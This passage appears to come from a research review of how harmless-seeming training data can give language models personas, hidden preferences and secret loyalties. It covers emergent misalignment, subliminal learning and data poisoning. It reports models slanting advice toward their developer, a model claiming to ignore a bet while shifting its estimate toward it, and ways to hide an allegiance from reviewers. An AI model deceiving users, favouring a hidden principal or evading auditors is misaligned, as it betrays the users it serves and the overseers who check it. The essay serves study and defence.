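In other words, no hypothesis narrower than $H$ fits the examples in $T$. One Tuesday closure is a tell-tale set for "Tuesdays only". A tell-tale set for "Tuesdays and Wednesdays" needs a closure on each day, because Tuesday closures alone would also fit "Tuesdays only". Angluin proved that, if a computer can list the hypotheses in a class and check whether an example fits each one, a learner can always eventually settle on the right hypothesis if and only if some procedure can list a tell-tale set for each hypothesis.

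A tell-tale set does not exclude broader hypotheses. For example, "closed every day" also fits the Tuesday closures, and the learner avoids it only by preferring a narrower hypothesis that fits.

A general rule sometimes has no tell-tale set. Suppose the class contains the rule "closed every Tuesday for ever" and every finite list of dates. However many Tuesday closures the diaries record, one of the lists contains exactly those dates. A model that had memorised the diaries would in effect have chosen that list. If it learns the rule instead, it does so because training favours some hypotheses over others, and the documents cannot guarantee that preference.

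Weaker preferences can be enough when evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. If the library closed equally often on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, ten closures picked at random would all be Tuesdays only once in 1,024 times. Each Tuesday closure is one bit of evidence against the broader hypothesis that it closes on both days. Training a language model to predict text has a similar effect, because the model's error is higher if it gives probability to Wednesday closures that never appear. But this reasoning requires a fair sample, because a diarist who goes to the library only on Tuesdays would write the same ten entries whether or not it also closed on Wednesdays.

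### What clues give a reviewer

Clues tolerate loss and error much better than shares do. Losing or misreading one share in the XOR scheme makes the secret unrecoverable, but the Netflix attack worked even when two of eight ratings were wrong. If 24 independent documents pointed to the lighthouse keeper and a reviewer removed half of them, the other twelve would still identify him.

Wen and Li also found re-identification hard to prevent when they tried to protect their interviews. They took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker, and masked the named people, places and organisations with a standard tool. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of them, because the evidence was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy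 from 75.1 to 34.2 percent, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as errors in the transcript.

The reviewer benefits too, because every clue, unlike a perfect share, leaks some information. A reviewer who suspects a particular target can score each document by how far it shifts the odds, then add up the scores. This takes one pass through the collection and doesn't require comparing documents with one another.

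A reviewer who doesn't suspect a particular disposition could keep a running total of the evidence for every candidate. Some totals will rise by chance, but if the documents are unrelated to a candidate, the probability that its odds grow by a factor of $x$ is at most $1/x$. With a million candidates, keeping the risk of any false alarm below 1 percent requires a factor of 100 million, or 26.6 bits. Fourteen of the keeper's attributes would provide that much evidence, two more than it took to identify him with 17 to 1 odds. In practice, the totals would also rise for innocent reasons, such as a large batch of sea stories, and nobody has a complete list of the dispositions a model might learn.

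Knowing how the details combine also helps prevent identification. Wen and Li used records of successful identifications to train a small model to mark the passages that revealed people's identities. Deleting those passages changed only 2.64 percent of the text and cut average identification accuracy to 35.1 percent, compared with 62.0 percent after masking names.

In re-identification, a Netflix record or a Reddit account already groups a person's details together. Training documents often lack this grouping. If one story describes a man who rises before dawn and another describes a man who mends his clothes, a model may have no way to tell that they are the same man. It can connect the documents only if they share some feature, such as a name like "City 50337" or a format in which the same assistant is always speaking. A reviewer could sort the documents by the same feature and read each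 group together.

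## Personas: from recognizing a character to acting as it

Twelve ordinary attributes were enough to single out the lighthouse keeper from a million other characters, but a model that has recognised him may still answer a question about tax forms in its usual voice. Harmless facts give a model a persona only if three things happen. The facts must single out a character (*identification*). The model must reply as that character instead of just knowing more about him (*adoption*). It must also show traits that the facts never mentioned, such as the keeper's distrust of telephones (*completion*). A December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues bears directly on whether harmless facts can do this, but it could not be consulted.

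Identification works by the counting rule from re-identification. Completion also follows from ordinary probability, provided the model already knows the character. Let $D$ be the documents about an unnamed man, $c$ a character he might be, and $t$ a trait. The probability that the man has the trait is then

$$P(t \mid D) = \sum_c P(c \mid D)\, P(t \mid c).$$

Here $P(t \mid c)$ comes from what the model learned before it saw the documents. Suppose the documents make it 94 percent probable that the man is the keeper. If the keeper has a 95 percent chance of distrusting telephones and other figures have a 5 percent chance, the probability that the man distrusts them is $0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.05$, or about 90 percent. Neither rule covers adoption, because both are about the man in the documents, not the assistant that answers questions.

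### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account in which all three steps are natural. To predict text by millions of different people, a model has to represent many kinds of speaker, real and fictional, so pretraining teaches it to simulate a large cast of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Every training example is then evidence about the Assistant. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is.

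The account explains *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to misbehave in one narrow field also misbehaves in others. A programmer who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user asks for insecure code, the same reply suggests only that the programmer is helpful, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. A reviewer who read only the replies could not tell the two datasets apart.

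Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also give an example that looks like completion. Someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably took the goal from what it had read about fictional AIs.

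*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from inside a model. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they picked the roughly 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested the effect of artificially strengthening each one.

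Of the ten features with the most control over misalignment, the most powerful was one the team called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning had amplified a feature the model already had.

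In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. It took only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

All of this fits a model selecting among characters it has already learned. But every training example in these experiments contained or rewarded something harmful, such as bad advice or unsafe code, so a good enough reviewer could have rejected each one individually. The experiments show that a model can adopt a familiar character from little evidence, but they leave open whether harmless evidence is enough.

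Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits account for everything an AI assistant does. They also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is.

### Form as well as content

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona explains much less than it seems to. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the fine-tuning data. The nearer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. For models without the fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the correlation didn't come from the questions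 themselves.

The team also found that changing a dataset's format while keeping its content, for instance by turning medical advice into short computer functions, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They then extracted the direction in each model's internal activity that was associated with misalignment. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, but models trained on code had quite different ones. Removing the code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.3 percent. This is hard to explain if the code model and the medical advice model had acquired the same evil character.

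Their main argument against the persona explanation is that a model playing a villain should be harmful everywhere, and the models fine-tuned on insecure code were not. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 for four fine-tuned models, but only −0.08 for the same four models when they were simply prompted to be evil.

The correlations behind that average vary widely. With the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.69 for one model, −0.66 for OLMo, and −0.65 for OLMo's fine-tuned version. Another language model assigned the harmfulness scores, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings. Distance also didn't predict the effects of rewording a question or adding a stray token to it, which were sometimes large.

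I would keep the idea of personas, but these results rule out its crude version, in which fine-tuning switches the model entirely from one character to another.

 A gradual version fits them better: training makes a character more probable, most of all where a question resembles the training data.

The form of the training text probably matters because it affects whether a model acts as a character or only recognizes it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified features similar to the toxic persona feature in four open-weight models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning models on these human-written texts made 21 of the 23 features checked more active, but did not reliably make the models misaligned.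 The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

Training on questions and answers that a language model had written on the same content did produce misaligned answers, up to 10.8 percent, with little loss of coherence. Content still mattered. In one comparison on Gemma 3, pairs based on the villain documents produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers, and pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 percent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that this kind of training attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

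This result shows the difference between recognizing a character and acting as it more clearly than any other here. The villain texts strengthened the model's internal representation of villains, but the assistant mostly went on answering as before. Reading a great deal about a character is apparently not enough to make the model adopt it.

Training on descriptions of a character can lead a model to act like that character if the descriptions apply to the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AIs behaving badly to pretraining data and found that the resulting assistant behaved worse. The assistant is an AI, so stories about AIs are partly about it, unlike stories about a lighthouse keeper. In another study they cite, a model trained on documents saying that it used a certain coding style only during evaluations then did so. Those documents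 named the model and stated the habit, so any reviewer looking for that habit would have found them.

### Playing a part and believing it

A model that adopts a character might hold the character's opinions or only recite them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. For each persona, the researchers collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

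Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. When a prompt then told the model whom to play, it identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. The researchers also had it assert one of the character's false beliefs, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. It stood by the belief 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for false statements the character would have rejected. The model had therefore adopted the character's outlook selectively but not very deeply. A probe for truth inside the model supported this, since it still classified the beliefs as false.

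Misaligned models behaved differently. After training on bad medical advice, Llama defended false claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time. The difference might have come from more training, so the researchers trained models on Lovelace's character and on bad medical advice with the same method and number of examples.

| Examples | Model | Defends false claims: Lovelace | Defends false claims: misaligned | Reasons from them: Lovelace | Reasons from them: misaligned |
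|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Qwen 3 8B | 10.0% | 40.8% | 31.7% | 65.8% |
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 90.0% |
| 7,049 | Qwen 3 8B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 90.8% |

The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the gap. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while misalignment training partly changes its view of the world. The behavioural evidence for this is open to doubt, because the two kinds of model had to defend different claims. The misaligned models also stood by false statements about neutral subjects such as geography, so some of their apparent conviction may be a general tendency to defend whatever they have said.

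A more thorough method raised the defence rate on Llama to 62 percent by training the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. So a persona can go deeper than role-play, but here it took training material that described the persona openly. That depth is probably necessary if the model should keep the lighthouse keeper's opinions when a user objects, but it may not be if the model only needs to talk like him.

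### How far a persona spreads

Teaching a model a persona that appears only in conversations about lighthouses changes it much less than teaching it one that appears everywhere. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, along with local personas for particular contexts. The effects of training should therefore spread widely if it changes the default persona, but stay within a particular context if it changes a local one.

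They trained 120 models, each with one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). If $B(s)$ is how often the model shows the habit under prompt $s$, the *narrowness* of what it learned under the training prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ is

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts}.$$

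A habit's narrowness is how much more often it appears under the training prompt than elsewhere, so a habit that appears 60 percent of the time under that prompt and 10 percent of the time elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. Generally, the further a prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default before training, the narrower the habit was afterwards, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

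The researchers also deliberately changed the prompted persona's distance from the default. To reduce it, they first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 points without the first step. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default doesn't fully explain it. They also tried the opposite, penalising changes to the default persona, which kept most of the cheating and the goblins confined to the training prompt.

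Zhao and colleagues tested only system prompts, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds when a document sets the context. If it does, stories in the keeper's voice would mainly affect conversations that resemble those stories, while the same mannerisms in ordinary assistant replies would affect a much wider range of conversations. That would agree with what Li's and Vetter's teams found about form.

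Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at spread between subjects instead. Their personas are general tendencies, giving unsafe advice or flattering the user, not named characters. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often a model shows the tendency in the field it trained on and $p_{\text{out}}$ how often it does so in another field, they found that

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

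where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 31 percent of the time, and one at 90 percent would reach 61 percent.

For each pair of fields, five models of different designs fell close to a single line relating how well a model learned the tendency in one field to how much it spread to the other. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so the tendency spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Updating only the model's last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery, which appeared about as often in new fields as in the original one.

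The line fit the models it was drawn from better than it predicted new ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its behaviour from the others, the typical prediction accounted for 94 percent of the variation in flattery but 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice. A developer could still test a model in one field and use such a line to estimate how far a tendency has spread. But the developer has to know which field to test, and there may be no such field for a persona scattered over thousands of unrelated stories.

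### Four characters

How much the documents have to supply depends on the character, and famous characters are the easiest case. Sturgeon and colleagues put biographical facts about each of their 15 personas into Llama's prompt, phrased as the model's own earlier answers and without naming the person. The model almost never took on the identity with four facts, but did so 25 percent of the time with ten and about 50 percent with 32. For the most famous figures, the rate reached 80 to 100 percent. These results are close to what the counting rule would predict, although the facts were in the prompt rather than the training data, and phrasing them as the model's own answers had already done much to make it adopt the persona.

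For more obscure figures, the same method had a success rate of 0 percent. Some of those zeros may have occurred because five of the personas were types, such as an Athenian chronicler, with no famous name to recognise. Still, as in re-identification, facts can't identify someone the model has no record of. To teach a model an obscure naturalist's character, the documents would have to supply nearly everything that sets him apart from other naturalists.

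When a character is invented, a model may have learned the type but not the individual. The five types shifted Llama's internal scores towards the beliefs of their time nearly as much as the ten real people did, by 0.82 on average compared with 0.90. Even a jumble of facts about the other personas produced about three-quarters of the effect of the right facts, although it had no such effect on the smaller Qwen model. So a model told only that its character is an old man by the sea may well give him oilskins and an interest in the weather, but nothing in that description would lead it to end all his advice with a remark about the tide. Similarly, nothing about the name Pangolin suggests a chatbot that answers in German, so Berglund's team had to write that habit into the training documents for their invented chatbot.

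The hardest case is a famous figure with one trait changed. Darwin wrote fondly about earthworms. Suppose the target is a Darwin who detests them but is otherwise the same. Documents about barnacles, coral reefs and the voyage of the *Beagle* are equally probable under both versions, so each one adds

$$\log_2 \frac{P(d \mid \text{altered Darwin})}{P(d \mid \text{real Darwin})} = \log_2 1 = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

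Ten thousand such fragments would identify Darwin beyond doubt without changing the odds between the two versions. They would also make completion work against the target, because the better the model recognises Darwin, the more likely it is to fill in his affection for worms.

Only documents that bear on earthworms can shift the odds towards the altered Darwin. Suppose the model starts at a million to one against him, and a rude remark about worms is 500 times as probable from him as from the real Darwin. Three such remarks would bring the odds to 125 to 1 in favour. In practice the model might attribute the remarks to some other Victorian naturalist, so the documents would also need to keep providing evidence that the speaker is Darwin.

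None of these studies tested an altered figure, but Marks and colleagues give similar advice to developers who want an assistant with unusual traits, such as being comfortable without lasting memory. They recommend adding examples to the training data because few fictional characters are like that.

Installing a persona therefore depends mostly on what the model already knows. A few documents can select a character if the model already has one that fits, but anything new about the character has to appear in the documents. These details don't always reveal the target character. A reviewer would have no reason to remove a naturalist's complaint about earthworms, but might well question advice on tax forms that ends by mentioning the tide.

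## Allegiances and preferences

A model that adopts the lighthouse keeper's whole manner can still serve its users faithfully, whereas a model with an allegiance favours someone's interests, though it may sound the same as ever. A secret allegiance to the tea merchant Marrow & Finch has four parts. The model has to know who its principal is, regard the merchant favourably, act on that attitude even at the user's expense, and keep the allegiance quiet. The secrecy distinguishes it from an assistant on the merchant's own website that openly recommends the merchant's tea.

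A model can easily learn from harmless documents who the principal is, and sometimes that may be enough to make it start deferring to that person. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's views on political questions in July 2025. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that is right, ordinary facts about who made the model led it to defer to a particular person. The agenda counts something as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose.

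### Liking, praising and serving

A model prefers Marrow & Finch if it names the merchant when asked for its favourite tea. It speaks well of the merchant if it praises the tea to users. It works for the merchant against the user if it recommends an expensive Marrow & Finch blend to someone who asked for the cheapest tea. Researchers often measure only the preference, because one short question is enough to test it.

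In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models and found that a model doesn't necessarily work harder for an outcome it prefers. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. The resulting rankings predicted about 94 percent of the model's other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

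Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. They preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt just urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so they could detect extra effort. Work done for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

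Models may favor a principal more readily by slanting their advice than by working harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, although the results for task performance were mixed or null. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found slanted advice in several leading models. They told a model that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company, then asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was its developer, Anthropic, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

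These biases are more than a matter of liking, because a slanted forecast leaves an investor who wants an accurate one worse off. However, the biases were often small, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors. In an exploratory experiment, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is a reason to be cautious about Zhou and Ackerman's null result, which covers only writing.

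These biases don't show what harmless fragments can do by themselves, because Claude didn't have to infer its relationship with Anthropic from scattered clues. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, covers that relationship.

### Keeping quiet

A model can keep an allegiance secret by hiding it or by not mentioning it, and the second may require no teaching. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asked how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad one otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest best estimate. Qwen models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good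 cause.

A model may also be unable to report a disposition, like the model that followed a trigger almost perfectly but did badly when asked whether it had one. In either case, documents that taught only the favourable attitude would produce a fairly secret allegiance.

Active hiding is more demanding, because the model has to notice that it is being investigated and change its behaviour. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, treats this as a separate condition from loyalty, and the one he is least sure future models will meet. He likens monitoring a model's written reasoning to keeping a human sleeper agent permanently attached to a brain scanner, but expects such monitoring to become harder as models improve.

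### A liking hidden in numbers

The most striking evidence that harmless data can convey a favourable attitude is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct one model, the *teacher*, to love a certain animal. They then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A second model, the *student*, trains on the remaining lists and may then have the same favourite animal.

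Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers to questions about animals. It was then trained on lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. A reviewer would see no reference to wolves in these lists, but after training the model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers.

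The lists still contain information about the teacher's instruction, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, proved that in theory they identify it. Let $s^*$ be the instruction, $s$ any other instruction, and $L(s)$ the model's average error when it predicts the lists under $s$. Then

$$L(s) = L(s^*) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\Big].$$

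The last term measures how much the probabilities of each reply differ between the two instructions, averaged over the requests $x$. It is zero if they never differ and positive otherwise, so no instruction can predict the lists better than the one that produced them. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but real experiments use limited, filtered data.

Hu and colleagues then built a tool to search for the instruction that makes the lists easiest for the original model to predict. In 18 of 20 attempts, it produced an instruction that named the right animal. For comparison, they had the language model GPT-5.4-mini read samples of the data and propose instructions over many rounds. None of its 20 attempts named the animal. Running the data through the right model can therefore reveal the target even if a reviewer who reads the whole collection learns nothing from it.

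### How small correlations add up

Each number list is slightly more probable from a teacher that loves wolves than from one that doesn't. This makes the lists easier to learn from than perfect shares in secret sharing, which contribute nothing on average. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) explains in general terms how such differences build up.

It starts from an approximate regularity in language models. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's request and $r$ a reply. The account assumes that one can represent the system prompt as a vector (a list of numbers) $\phi(s)$, and the request and reply together as another vector $\psi(p, r)$, so that

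$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. About 10,000 entries are enough for a good approximation, which is very few compared with the number of texts. This account is called *log-linear* because the logarithm of the probability is linear in each vector.

Now let $s$ be "You really love wolves", and let $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ be the difference between that prompt and an empty one. A training example favours wolves if $\langle v, \psi(p, r) \rangle$ is positive, which means the prompt would make that reply more probable. Most examples have nothing to do with wolves and score very close to zero. But fine-tuning responds to the sum of the examples, so the model moves towards loving wolves if

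$$\Big\langle v, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(p_i, r_i) \Big\rangle > 0$$

by a large enough margin. It then behaves somewhat as if the prompt were present.

Suppose each example pushes the model 0.02 units towards wolves and 1 unit in a random direction. After 100 examples, the pushes towards wolves add up to 2 units, while the random ones, which partly cancel, add up to about 10. After 10,000 examples, the pushes towards wolves add up to 200 units and the random ones to about 100. The Ostrey diaries worked similarly, except that a person could see why an errand postponed to Wednesday bears on the library's opening hours.

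Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the account on real *preference data*, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They found subsets that made models favour an animal, take on an evil ruler's persona, or reply in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish. The same subsets affected different families of models. Hu and colleagues used the same method to select subsets of the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset that made models sycophantic or misaligned.

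Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of Aden-Ali's team, conclude that such data amplifies a model's existing tendencies and doesn't give it new information. That would limit how much it could help an obscure principal like the merchant Marrow & Finch, which language models don't already know about as they do wolves and evil rulers. Training on numbers might make a model fonder of tea, but some document would probably have to introduce the merchant by name.

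### When the effect appears

Subliminal learning from numbers is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. The student mentioned wolves in 1.0 percent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. When the researchers updated all the student's weights, the effect disappeared.

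The effect also depended on context. The student had trained with a system prompt containing "You are Qwen". Without that prompt, it mentioned wolves in at most 13.1 percent of answers at any rank. For preferences for cats and eagles, activating the add-on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while activating it everywhere else produced very little.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes the conclusion that LoRA is responsible. In its experiments, students trained at high ranks needed many more distinct number lists than those trained at low ranks, and repeating the same 10,000 lists did not make up for having fewer. When the student trained on preference data instead, the effect grew with rank. Hu and colleagues also recovered the teacher's favourite animal from datasets that had produced no effect in their students, then produced the effect in some of those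 students by training them differently. A dataset that leaves one student unchanged may therefore still affect another.

The teacher and student usually have to come from the same model. This is a problem for the log-linear account, which assumes that $\psi$ is similar in every model and so seems to predict that number lists should work across models too. The assumption apparently holds better for ordinary text, so an outsider trying to influence an unknown model through its pretraining data could expect ordinary text to work better than number lists.

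### Shared meanings and private associations

Ordinary text can carry a preference from one model to another because some of its associations exist in the world. As a commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) points out, tweed is more common in Britain, so any model might connect the two. By contrast, a link between wolves and a particular number may exist only in one model's weights. Inference by meaning uses the first kind of association, so a reviewer can in principle follow it, even if no single document reveals much.

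The post reports that text generated by Gemma 3 12B gave three other models, two of them from different developers, a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed references to the subject, then told another model what to look for and had it discard anything suspicious. The remaining text still had themes. Public transport was a favoured answer to climate change in the New York data, and the phrase "forging ahead" appeared repeatedly in the Stalin data. Models trained on clean control data did not acquire the preferences.

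A commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand examples from each dataset, along with the post's explanation of the effect. Claude identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers separately asked Claude what was wrong with the first three datasets without explaining the effect, and it got only the Stalin data right, describing it as pro-Russian and anti-Western. A reviewer that reads many documents together can detect some shared meanings, but knowing there is something to find helps a great deal.

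Some researchers and commenters think one mechanism underlies both effects, since in both cases many weak influences add up. Others would reserve the term "subliminal" for associations specific to a model. The distinction matters more for screening than for the mathematics, because a reviewer built on a different model might recognize a shared meaning but may be unable to detect a model-specific association.

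Attitudes can also affect how a model judges people, not only what it names as a favourite. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, trained three models on stories and computer code written by a biased model, none of which mentioned the group it was biased against. They then asked questions such as who was likely to have planted a bomb. The questions gave too little information to tell, so the only correct answer was "unknown". Their bias score, which goes up to 100, rises when a model chooses the stereotyped answer instead of "unknown".

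| Model | Average rise after stories | Average rise after code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

The largest single rise was 46.3 points, for a stereotype of Muslims as dangerous. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Cho and colleagues found that the effect depended strongly on how well aligned the teacher was and how compatible with the student. Scoring documents with the log-linear account detected some of the contamination.

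These figures probably overstate the effect of the hidden bias. They give the highest score reached at any point in training and compare it with the original model's score, not with that of a model trained on similar text from an unbiased teacher. Some of the rise could have come from fine-tuning itself or from a more general misalignment. The stereotypes must also have appeared many times in the models' pretraining data, so the stories only had to strengthen them.

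### Singling out the principal

The pro-Stalin data often produced models that preferred Lenin. More strictly filtered Catholicism data tended to produce a liking for Eastern Orthodoxy, and models trained on the British data often focused on Ireland instead. The post concludes that stricter filtering reduced the attack's precision more than its strength.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose Marrow & Finch is one of three old family merchants in Ostrey, and compare the hypothesis that the model should favour Marrow & Finch alone with the hypothesis that it should favour all three equally. A story that praises loose-leaf tea from a dented tin is equally probable under both, so it can't distinguish them, just as documents about barnacles couldn't distinguish the altered Darwin from the real one. From such stories alone, the model would probably learn the broader preference if that was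 easier to represent. If a story can name only one merchant, each one that names Marrow & Finch is three times as probable under the narrower hypothesis, so seven of them multiply the odds in its favour by $3^7$, or about 2,200. Deleting every mention of Marrow & Finch removes this evidence but leaves the general preference for old merchants.

Contrast examples, which here would be stories in which a character finds another family merchant's tea unremarkable, also distinguish between the hypotheses. If each story were twice as probable under the narrower hypothesis, ten would shift the odds toward it by a factor of about a thousand. Lamerton and Roger found that a model trained without contrast examples was less selective about whom it served, and that its mistakes mostly involved politically similar figures.

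A reviewer would not remove a story because a character was unimpressed by a cup of tea. But someone who already suspected an allegiance to Marrow & Finch could check whether the collection described the merchant's closest rivals with unusually little enthusiasm. An auditor could also ask the trained model about people or organisations closely related to a suspected principal, because a test that counted only mentions of Stalin would miss a model that had come to admire Lenin.

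Banerjee thinks defenders can list the principals worth worrying about. He counts roughly 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. This makes secret loyalties easier to look for than misalignment in general, which could take any form. However, the list would miss a loyalty to an ordinary person, such as a tea merchant.

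### From a bias to a loyalty

It is much less certain whether scattered documents could produce a sophisticated loyalty, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoning pretraining data would work, because the method is so indirect and such a loyalty may require precise changes to behaviour. But they also argue that a simple bias and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is. If so, data that makes today's model speak well of someone might lead a more capable model to plan on that person's behalf.

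Capability would certainly help a model serve a principal it was already committed to, but it is less clear that capability would create the commitment. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study could write good essays and had consistent preferences, yet they wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. But the slanted forecasts that Betley and colleagues found came from some of the most capable models available, and Grok 4 consulted Musk's views even though, according to xAI, nobody intended it to. Both cases show that a favourable attitude can affect a model's conduct without anyone specifying what it should do, though neither is close to scheming.

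*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes two ways a loyalty can be broad. It can apply in many situations instead of only after a trigger, and it can let the model choose its actions instead of prescribing one. Experiments have produced narrow loyalties, but the agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones, even when researchers control the training directly.

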